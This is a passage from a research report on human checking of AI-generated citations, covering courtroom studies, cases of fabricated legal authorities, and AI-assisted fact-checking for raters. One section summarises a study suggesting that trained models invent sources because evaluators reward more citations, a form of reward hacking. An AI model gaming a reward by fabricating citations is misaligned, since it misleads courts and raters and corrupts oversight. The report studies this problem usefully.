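| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The charge-off balance is the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Errors on this requirement fell by 62%, the largest statistically significant reduction. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 217 reviews per group, that reduction was 53% and the overall gain in accuracy was 4.9 points, so the main result doesn't depend much on which cases the researchers included.

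### Fewer valid claims rejected

Accuracy is a poor measure of how many defects the students caught, because 93.8% of the requirements were satisfied. Someone who marked every requirement "Satisfied" without opening a file would have been slightly more accurate than the students with the assistant, who were right 93.6% of the time.

The published rates are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them:

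| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfied requirements caught | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | 145 of 1,339 (10.8%) | 77 of 1,339 (5.8%) |
| Total errors | 167 | 91 |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors, with 68 fewer wrongful rejections but only eight fewer missed defects. On the signal detection measures from the first section, their sensitivity to defects rose from about 1.9 to 2.6 while their criterion stayed at about 0.28, so they had not simply become more lenient. A court that already approves nearly every request has more to gain from catching defects than from rejecting fewer valid claims, although wrongful rejections matter because the debt buyer may have to file again and the court may have to review the case again.

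The evidence that the assistant helped students catch defects is much thinner:

| Requirement | Defects caught by students alone | Defects caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and four-year limit | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Chain of title | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

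Six of the eight extra defects came from one requirement, that the debt buyer request no more than it did in the complaint. For the other four requirements combined, the number caught rose only from 56 to 58 out of 71. It fell by one for the debtor's address. In the earlier version of the analysis, it also fell for the charge-off balance, so results for single requirements can change direction when the researchers alter the sample slightly.

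Overall, students caught nine percentage points more defects with the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 21 points if the reviews are treated as independent. For defects serious enough to prevent judgment, students alone caught 8 of 11 and students with the assistant caught 9. Worledge and colleagues caution that the small number of defects limits what can be concluded from these figures.

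### When the assistant was wrong

The defects were in debt buyers' filings, not in the AI's output, so the shares of defects caught don't measure how often the students caught AI errors. By the same reconstruction, 106 of the assistant's 1,428 recommendations (7.4%) were wrong.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, so the students must have corrected at least 54 and accepted at most 52. They made 91 errors in total, so at least 39 must have come from overruling a correct recommendation. The students' detection rate of over 50% was higher than the 27% among Kim and colleagues' chatbot users who had sources, but the students had training, a checklist and the complete file.

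Where the assistant was wrong, students who saw its recommendation generally did slightly worse than students who judged the same requirements without it. The differences appeared across requirements, and Worledge and colleagues interpret them as over-reliance. Skitka's participants also did better on average with an aid but worse when it failed, though the harm was much larger in their case.

Some students seem to have accepted mistakes they would have avoided by working alone, even with a verified quotation in front of them. Citations may still have reduced the harm, since recommendations without quotations might have misled the students more often. The experiment had no group that could test this.

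### Separating the quotations from the advice

No group saw the recommendations without quotations, so the study could not measure the effect of the citations. Much of the improvement could have come from the advice alone. A student who copied every recommendation would have made 106 errors, compared with 167 for students without the assistant. Copying without reading any quotations would therefore have produced about 80% of the observed reduction in errors.

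The students corrected most of the mistakes, so they didn't copy everything. But they might have found those mistakes in the case file, which both groups could open, rather than in the quotations. The study websites recorded decisions, time and confidence, but not whether students read the quotations. Kim and colleagues varied the sources separately in their experiment and found that they reduced agreement with wrong answers. It is reasonable to think the quotations helped here too, but we can't say by how much.

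The time limit could also have affected the comparison. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Students without the assistant were slower, so they probably left more requirements unfinished and missed more defects. This could explain part of the difference in defects caught, but not the larger difference in wrongful rejections, because marking a requirement as satisfied can't cause a wrongful rejection.

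Court staff have less than half as much time as the students did. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit would hurt unaided reviewers most, so the assistant might help staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch. That is plausible, but the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on AI estimates under time pressure. Hurried staff could therefore catch more defects in the filings but also accept more of the assistant's mistakes.

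Experience could make reviewers better or worse at catching errors. Staff who have handled hundreds of cases may recognize a bad recommendation faster than a student can. But they may also come to trust an assistant that is right 93% of the time, and that gradual change would be hard to observe in a four-hour study.

The answers used for scoring are also somewhat uncertain. Law students produced them, spending an average of 14 minutes per case. In the earlier version of the paper, annotators agreed on the last payment requirement 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Taking the majority of three annotations makes the answers more reliable, but some decisions recorded as errors may have been defensible.

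### Checking must be cheaper than doing the task

Worledge and colleagues suggest using this kind of assistant for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. If confirming a recommendation takes at least as long as reviewing the requirement from scratch, a citation gives a busy reviewer little reason to check, because the only way to save time is to accept the recommendation unchecked.

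The time savings mostly fit this argument. They were 30% to 34% for the four requirements that involve searching several pages for specific facts. The saving was 7% for agreement to the debt, which usually depends on a document in a predictable place. It was 18% for chain of title, where the reviewer has to find the relevant passages and then follow the debt from one owner to the next. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant.

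A quotation also makes some answers much easier to check than others. If the assistant reports that the debtor's address is on page 31, the reviewer can look at that page, but if it reports that the address is missing, it has nothing to quote and the reviewer may have to search all 55 pages. This could explain why most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. A student working alone who can't find an address may conclude that it isn't there, and a quotation corrects that mistake immediately.

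An earlier experiment tested AI help that pointed to text without recommending an answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to answer questions about three legal complaints. They randomly assigned students to get no AI help, a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the text, or both. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

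Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, while those without help took more than 22, so highlighting cut the time by 29.7%. The summary alone saved no time, and adding it to the highlighting seemed to reduce the benefit. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The time saved by highlighting is close to the 25.9% in the default judgment study, even though the highlighting came with no advice. Pointing to the right passage may account for much of the assistant's effect on speed, and its recommendations may account for more of its effect on accuracy. This is only a guess, because the tasks in the two studies were so different.

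Highlighting also may not have worked by helping students find answers. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, and in a parallel study Nielsen and colleagues found that it didn't change how readers divided their time between sections of a document. The experiment also can't show whether highlighting helps people catch AI errors, because the researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI summary ready to publish, which was true of 58 of the 100 they considered.

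Nielsen and colleagues describe a smaller study that is closer to a reviewer's work. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for correctness and style. The same kind of highlighting cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. A simpler version, which highlighted words that also appeared in the summary, saved no time. The study had only two participants and didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it shows at most that highlighting can make checking faster.

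### The rule on the checklist

The default judgment study varied evidence citations and advice, but not rule citations. Both groups used the same checklist of legal requirements, with section numbers attached. The checklist broke each requirement into questions about what the file contained, so much of the work of applying the law was already done. In the refund example, every employee would get a form asking whether the goods were defective. Worledge and colleagues note that the checklist may have improved accuracy, and that the court had no standard equivalent.

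If the checklist misstates the law, quotations from the file won't reveal it. The first question about the last payment date may be an example. The question is whether the complaint gives that date, and it cites section 1788.58(a)(5) of the Civil Code. But FindLaw's text of that provision requires "the date of default or the date of the last payment", so a complaint that gave only the date of default would fail the question even though it satisfied the provision. The court may have good reason to want the payment date, such as checking whether the claim is too old. Still, the experiment could not have detected a mistake of this kind, because the students, the annotators and the assistant all used the same requirements.

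In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), California judge Karin Schwartz argues that default review suits AI because so much of it is structured, but warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than any single judge. Schwartz wants courts to be able to see which rule a system applied as well as which records it reviewed. A reviewer who could see only the quotation about 4 December 2022 could not discover that the question itself was wrong.

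Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court before it adopts the assistant permanently. Stanford University (2026) has also announced real-world trials with the court in eviction cases, including one of AI error checks. These could show whether staff keep correcting the AI system's mistakes once they use it routinely.

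## False and misused authorities in legal work

Lawyers cite statutes and earlier decisions to support almost everything they ask a court to do, so a brief drafted with AI contains many citations to rules. The lawyer who signs the brief, the opposing lawyer and the judge all have reason to check the citations, but court records describe many cases in which at least one of them did not.

### Lacey v. State Farm

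In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a California federal court, the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the insurer could withhold as privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle such disagreements, asked for additional briefs in April 2025. According to his sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025), about nine of the 27 legal citations in the plaintiff's ten-page brief were wrong in some way.

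The false citations came from an outline by a senior lawyer at the firm Ellis George, who was preparing for another trial. The lawyer researched the question with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, then emailed the outline to K&L Gates, the other firm representing the plaintiff, without mentioning AI. The drafting team put citations from the outline into the brief and added many more of its own.

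Apparently nobody at either firm checked the outline's citations before filing. In sworn declarations, a K&L Gates partner said they had no doubts about the citations because they had worked with the sender for years, and they presumed someone would check them at the final stage. The sender assumed someone already had, despite having read the California bar's guidance on AI and knowing about the duty to verify sources.

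Automation bias explains only part of this. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that AI had produced anything, so they were trusting a respected colleague rather than a machine. In an ordinary email, the citations looked the same as ones the colleague had read. Reviewers who are told to be careful with AI output can't follow that advice unless they know which text came from AI.

Two of the authorities caught Wilner's attention because they seemed to strongly support the plaintiff. The brief quoted *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, as holding that an insurer's internal claims files are generally not privileged unless a lawyer wrote or requested them. It also cited *Booth v. Allstate* for the statement that "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" and went to the legal database Westlaw to read more.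 The *National Steel* quotation was not in the opinion. Searches for *Booth* by its citation and by the parties' names found nothing.

Wilner opened these cases out of interest, not suspicion, so the citations both made the argument more convincing and led a reader to the evidence that it was unsound. A less striking citation might have gone unread. Wilner's first email to the lawyers didn't mention *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, another case in the brief that seems not to exist. The lawyers identified it only after Wilner ordered them to review every citation.

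### Why the corrected brief was still wrong

Wilner emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm on 14 April to ask about *National Steel* and *Booth*. About two hours later, they filed a new version that dealt with those two citations but left about half a dozen other AI errors in place. The K&L Gates partner later described having been confident that the problem was probably limited to the two citations Wilner had found, and that formatting and filing difficulties that day had caused it.

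The lawyers seem to have treated the two bad citations as isolated mistakes, when they were also a reason to doubt the other 25. They hadn't yet asked where the two had come from, and the answer would have cast doubt on everything else in the outline. Masnick (2026) describes a similar, later incident in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

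The original brief cited *Booth* to support a sentence about how sceptical California courts are of broad privilege claims in insurance disputes. In the new version, the lawyers kept the sentence and cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision instead, which is much quicker than checking whether the sentence is true. Wilner noted that the Arizona decision may have relied partly on California law, but it was an odd choice to support a claim about California courts.

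Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. Wilner also disregarded the plaintiff's additional briefs and denied the plaintiff's request for documents. The false citations were close to the actual law, but Wilner called this a weak defence. This similarity makes error detection harder to measure, because a judge who couldn't find *Booth* and rejected the sentence it supported might have rejected a correct statement of law.

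### Courts that relied on invented cases

Wilner wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals found that a trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce did rely on two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in US trial courts. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, and the Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back to the trial court.

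The lawyer and the trial judge either missed or never looked for a fault that a database search would have revealed. The wife's side searched for it because they had the strongest reason to.

Judges can also introduce false authorities. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) cites a tracker that had attributed 16 incidents to judges by April 2026. Williams cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which 30% reported using AI for legal research. A false citation in a ruling may be more dangerous than one in a brief, because later readers expect a court to have read what it cites.

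### What the database of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of such incidents. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Each case in *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision by a court or tribunal, so the total is not a count of false citations or briefs. Charlotin requires the court to have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although the database includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged and never confirmed. Charlotin does not try to cover fake citations unrelated to AI.

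One entry can cover many faults. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Reading the cited text is therefore not enough to expose a fabricated citation if the same system produced both.

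Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, a little over halfway through the quarter. He mostly attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

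Lee (2026), a barrister, is less relaxed in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee had expected technology to solve the problem by now and writes, "I was proved wrong." Lee's British list reached 100 entries in October 2026. It is looser than Charlotin's because it mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed uses of AI with related false citations.

The two could both be right, since a falling number of cases can still be too many. The latest figures may understate recent incidents, because a court needs time to notice a false citation and rule on it, and Charlotin needs time to find the ruling. Judges may also write about fake citations less often as these become familiar.

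### Why the count gives no error rate

To appear in the database, a false citation has to get past the person filing it and then be noticed by someone else. The number of recorded cases is roughly

*N* · *f* · (1 − *k*) · *r*

where *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *f* is the share whose drafts contain a faulty citation, *k* is the share of those drafts that the filer corrects in time, and *r* is the chance that a court notices a remaining fault and its decision reaches the database. The question for human review is the size of *k*, and the count can't answer it.

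The 2,334 cases in the database could have arisen whether filers checked citations carefully or much less carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people prepared a million filings with AI and 5% of the drafts contained a faulty citation. If filers corrected 90% of those 50,000 faulty drafts, 5,000 reached a court and the database recorded about 47% of them. If filers corrected only half, 25,000 reached a court and the database recorded about 9%.

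AI use has also grown quickly. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but a rise that large could have multiplied the number of incidents even if nobody became less careful. If AI use kept growing during 2026, the fall in recorded cases that year is more encouraging than it looks, unless courts became worse at noticing or reporting the faults.

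People representing themselves account for most of the incidents. They were involved in 803 (60%) of the 1,345 that Cheong and colleagues cite from April 2026, while lawyers were involved in 509 (38%). Lee's provisional figures for Britain are 64% and 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not establish how the two groups' error rates compare, and neither does the larger list. That comparison would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI and how closely the courts read them.

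The 509 incidents involving lawyers are the most useful for the question of automation bias. They clearly show that trained readers sometimes file authorities they have not read, even though reading authorities is part of their job and they risk a public penalty. The incidents involving people without lawyers are weaker evidence of carelessness, because many of those people can't afford the databases they could use to check a case.

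The records also tend to overrepresent the types of error that are easiest to detect. A judge can establish in a few minutes that a case doesn't exist, but a misreading takes longer to find and can be a matter of opinion. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists fabricated citations as the most common error in incidents up to December 2025, with misrepresented precedents also frequent. But in the Colombian test described in the first section, citations to real norms that did not support the claim outnumbered invented norms by about 28 to one. The models, legal systems and tasks were different, so that ratio won't carry over to US courts.

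Lawyers made citation errors before they had AI. Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who built the test of brief-checking software described in the first section, mention a made-up citation in a 2009 filing, though they consider such cases rare. Their software also found mistakes in briefs from before 2022, including a wrong volume number. Without a comparable search of older filings, we can't tell how many of today's errors are due to AI, although the large number of wholly invented cases is clearly new.

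### What a named case gives an opponent

Incidents like *Lacey* reflect badly on the lawyers who filed the false citations, but they also show that citing authority can make a claim easier to check. If the brief had claimed, without naming *Booth*, that insurers can't use privilege to hide bad faith, Wilner would have had to research California privilege law to test the claim. Testing the citation took two searches, which an opponent with no special knowledge of insurance law could also have run.

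In the detection model from the first section, a fabricated case has a high detection rate once somebody looks it up, so catching it depends mainly on whether anyone does. Litigation should do well here because each side has a reason to find fault with the other's authorities. Few other reviewers have an opposing party to check citations for them. A customer refused a refund under clause 4.3, for example, may never see the policy.

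Opposing lawyers also fail to check citations. Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that judges have admonished lawyers for failing to notice and report fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't reported the errors. These lawyers were reading an adversary's brief, so trust in a colleague can't explain the lapse. They may have been short of time or thought their arguments were good enough without checking the citations.

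The incidents don't show whether citations help overall, because no court has received the same AI-drafted briefs with and without authorities. A court would probably reject a brief for citing none.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Legal research companies responded to fabrication by connecting language models to their own databases, so that the models could cite retrieved cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested this approach in *Hallucination-Free?*, the 2024 study behind the first section's example of an overruled panel decision. They put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it was cited for.

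By that definition, the tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to Cheong and colleagues. Access to a database evidently helped, but the answers still needed checking.

The companies and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations that were free of hallucinations. That can be true if every link leads to a real case, even when the case doesn't support the sentence before it. The Stanford definition is more useful to someone who has to rely on the answer, because an irrelevant case can mislead as badly as an invented one.

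Thomson Reuters and the researchers also disagreed about which product to test. The first version of the study covered the company's Practical Law tool, which the company said wasn't its product for case law research. The researchers replied that they had been unable to get access to that product, and they added it once they could. Some of their questions were deliberately difficult, including some based on a false premise, so the rates are not estimates of how often the tools failed in everyday use.

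The study is now out of date on the products it tested. Even in 2024, it could not show how many errors lawyers would catch, because its headline rates combine wrong answers with answers whose sources did not support them, and no lawyers reviewed the answers as part of the test. Williams found that existing studies measure how often legal AI fails but not how likely someone is to notice.

Newer tests have found similar faults in other systems. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). For each problem, they asked for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Ten of the problems concerned recent changes, mainly a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven of the ten right, Perplexity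 six and Meta AI five. All three scored at least 80% on basic questions about offer and acceptance.

The chatbots were often highly confident in their wrong answers. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the 60 problems, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The instructions told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite conclusion, which probably encouraged this confidence. Ten problems are also too few to rank the chatbots on the new law. Still, the result illustrates how a reviewer could encounter an outdated rule backed by a real statute and stated without any sign of doubt.

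One of the Indian examples would be hard to catch even by reading the source. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. A lawyer who checked the citation by reading the 2022 judgment would find what the chatbot had described.

### What public defenders found when they read the cases

Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. Several had noticed misgrounded citations in their work. One said that the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis produce text that "sounds reasonable" but often cite cases for principles that aren't in them. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the state's courts are split and name a case in which the court accepted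 the defence on certain conditions. When the defender read the case, that was not in it.

Another defender asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. The tool offered a decision from a case that had involved a mistrial, but the mistrial had ended the defendant's first trial and the decision was about a later one. The tool seems to have found the case through the word "mistrial", even though the decision dealt with a different issue.

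Both defenders caught the error by reading the opinion. Neither their accounts nor the court database can show how common such errors are, because both include only the mistakes people noticed. The group was small, and 59% of them had never used AI for their work. All 17 stressed the need for human verification, but one expected that colleagues under time pressure would be tempted to accept AI output without checking it.

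Reading the opinion also requires access to it. One of the defenders, who works alone, could not afford Westlaw and relied on the state bar's free database. Someone in that position may be able to confirm from a case's name and number that it exists, but be unable to read the relevant page.

### More citations from newer models

Liu and colleagues tested whether better models make these problems less important, using eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default on the free service. They gave every version the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases.

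| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 27 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o version (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 84% |

The last column is a calculation for a brief as long as the one in *Lacey*. It assumes that each citation has the same chance of being false, regardless of the others. False citations probably cluster in some documents, so more briefs would have none and the others would have several.

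GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the best GPT-4o version (*p* = 0.001), so the improvement was not steady. These figures are also minimums, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for claims they don't support.

The newer models also made checking harder by putting more citations in each document and citing less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. A lawyer may recognize a misdescribed landmark decision from memory, but will have to look up an obscure one. More varied citations can also improve an argument, so checking became harder partly because the models became more useful.

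Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem was not correcting itself and that the number of court filings with hallucinated citations was growing steadily. Charlotin's more recent figures decline through 2026, which suggests that this has changed. The experiment ended with a model from late 2025 and covered only the free service, so both accounts could be accurate for their time. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible for fabricated cases in particular, since software can search a database for a case before citing it.

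### Law students' reports of their own checking

Experience with fabricated cases might teach people to check. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they verify AI citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. John and colleagues interpret this as people starting to check after they have been fooled.

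Checking more could just as well be the reason students encounter more fabrications, since someone who never looks up a case will rarely discover that it is fake. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, and this one used a convenience sample, meaning students who were easy to recruit.

In the survey, 81.6% of students knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The students did not have to find errors in a document, so the survey provides no detection rate, and the verification scores are the students' own estimates.

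### What looking up a case leaves unchecked

The quickest way to check a legal citation is to search for the case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a search catches only non-existent cases and mismatched names, and that finding the other errors they classify requires the text of the opinion.

The *Lacey* brief shows how much that leaves out. Two of its lawyers separately went through every citation and listed the same ten that needed correcting:

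| Fault | Citations | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 2 | Searching for the case |
| The case is real, but the quoted words are inaccurate or aren't a quotation | 6 | Reading the opinion |
| The case is real, but the page number is wrong | 2 | Opening the cited page |

Searching for each case would have flagged *Booth* and *Davis* but not the other eight. Some of the errors in those eight were harmless, such as quotation marks around a fair paraphrase. The invented passage from *National Steel* was serious because it supported the plaintiff's main argument by quoting as precedent words that the real opinion did not contain.

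Lawyers can also remove the visible sign of an error without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer took the quotation marks off invented quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law. Searching for the exact words then proves nothing, because they are no longer presented as a quotation. The reader has to understand the opinion well enough to see that it doesn't support the statement.

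Some false claims concern the relationship between two cases. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses 3,396 claims to test whether AI models can recognize false or unsupported claims about court decisions. One type of claim brings in a relevant precedent that the decision never cites. If the precedent is a real case, a reviewer who searches for both cases will find them, but must read the whole decision to be sure it doesn't cite the precedent.

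When a brief leaves out an authority, like the missing clause 9.1 in the refund example, the reader has no name to search for. Williams reports that a New York judge has identified such omissions as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which often ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeal court.

Courts have a partial remedy that a shop lacks, because the opposing lawyer does independent research to win the case. That lawyer will often find the omitted decision without asking whether the other side used AI. This doesn't work if the opposing lawyer has no time for the research, or if there is no opposing lawyer, as in a default judgment.

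## Fact-checking assistants for people who rate AI outputs

When someone rating answers for an AI company overlooks a false citation, the mistake can affect how a model behaves, whereas a lawyer who overlooks one mostly harms a single case. Companies ask people to grade or compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well. If raters prefer an answer because of a citation that doesn't support it, they may be training the model to repeat the error and to cite badly.

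Developers originally added citations to the rating process to help raters. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite to attach word-for-word quotations to its answers so that raters could quickly judge whether the evidence supported each answer. They also warned that a quotation can support a false answer.

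Some evidence suggests that training can favour bad citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% in those with further training. A simple evaluator that looked at surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed, scored the second group's output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. It is plausible but unproven that raters taught the models to invent sources, because Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, and models that have simply learned to follow instructions might also invent sources when someone asks for them.

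### A fact-checking task for ordinary raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of AI help for raters at Google DeepMind. Each rater judged whether a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate, and could search the web. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct.

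The raters were crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They completed a short tutorial and had to pass a quiz. Those who received AI help were also told that it could be wrong, and the warning appeared again beside the help.

The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Its citations were to evidence, and software ensured that the quotations matched the search results word for word, so there was no risk of invented quotations.

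### How AI confidence decided who rated what

The assistant alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority view of several raters. A company interested only in average accuracy would therefore have dropped the raters. Jain and colleagues looked instead for sentences that people judged more accurately than the assistant did.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common label as the assistant's answer. Its confidence was the share of usable results with that label, so if 20 of 33 were labelled "accurate", the confidence was 61%. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the label chosen by the majority of raters, and otherwise they kept the assistant's.

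| Assistant's confidence | Sentences | Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | about 111 |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 125 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the reported percentages. The raters' majority was right on 71.3% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, so giving these to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

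This division raises the error rate that raters face. The assistant was wrong on about one in eight of all the sentences, but on two in five of those that reached people. Habitually agreeing with the assistant, which would be sensible across the full set, is therefore a poor habit for raters. The division also leaves more than half of the assistant's mistakes in sentences that no person sees, where a citation can't help anyone catch them.

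### Quotations with and without the AI's conclusion

Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. In one group, raters saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The results below compare each group with unaided raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, split by whether the assistant's label was right. Some groups never saw that label.

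| Shown to raters | Accuracy when the label was right | Accuracy when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall label | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall label and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations and reasoning, without labels | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and labels | Higher | Lower |
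| Quotations, reasoning, labels and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than unaided raters overall (73.3% against 67.3%). The signal detection measures from the first section help explain the difference. In the next table, rejecting a label means giving the opposite answer, whether or not the rater saw the label.

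| Shown to raters | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Quotations, reasoning and labels | about 45% | 14% | about 0.95 | about 0.60 |

The 45% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters shown reasoning and labels were only slightly better than unaided raters at telling right labels from wrong ones, but much more inclined to agree with either. Raters shown quotations without a conclusion became better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

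Both assisted groups in this table could read quotations from the web, so quotations didn't protect raters from over-reliance when presented with an argument and a verdict. This matters for rule citations, which almost always come with a conclusion.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The drop in accuracy when the assistant was wrong had a *p*-value below 0.001 for the groups that saw reasoning and labels. The overall gain from quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023, but nine kinds of help were each compared with none, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a value below about 0.006.

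Jain and colleagues also point out that the assistant can give the wrong label even when it has found good evidence. It may have quoted a useful page but misread it, and a rater who saw only the quotation could still reach the right answer. That would explain why the quotations did no harm when the label was wrong. Raters would find it harder to benefit in this way from a clause that doesn't apply, because the assistant's mistake was choosing that clause.

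The two opposing cases neither helped nor hurt. Arguments for several provisions had seemed more useful in the content-reporting experiment, but raters here had twice as much text to read as in the next-longest format, and many may have ignored it. Every form of help slowed raters down, whereas law students given quotations from the case file worked faster. The students had to search each file anyway, while some unaided raters may have searched little.

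### Practice and bonuses

Evidence-only help looked even better in a later round open to all previous participants. Combining these raters' majority votes with the assistant's high-confidence labels gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points above the result with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, when people had less practice, so the gain can't all be credited to the quotations.

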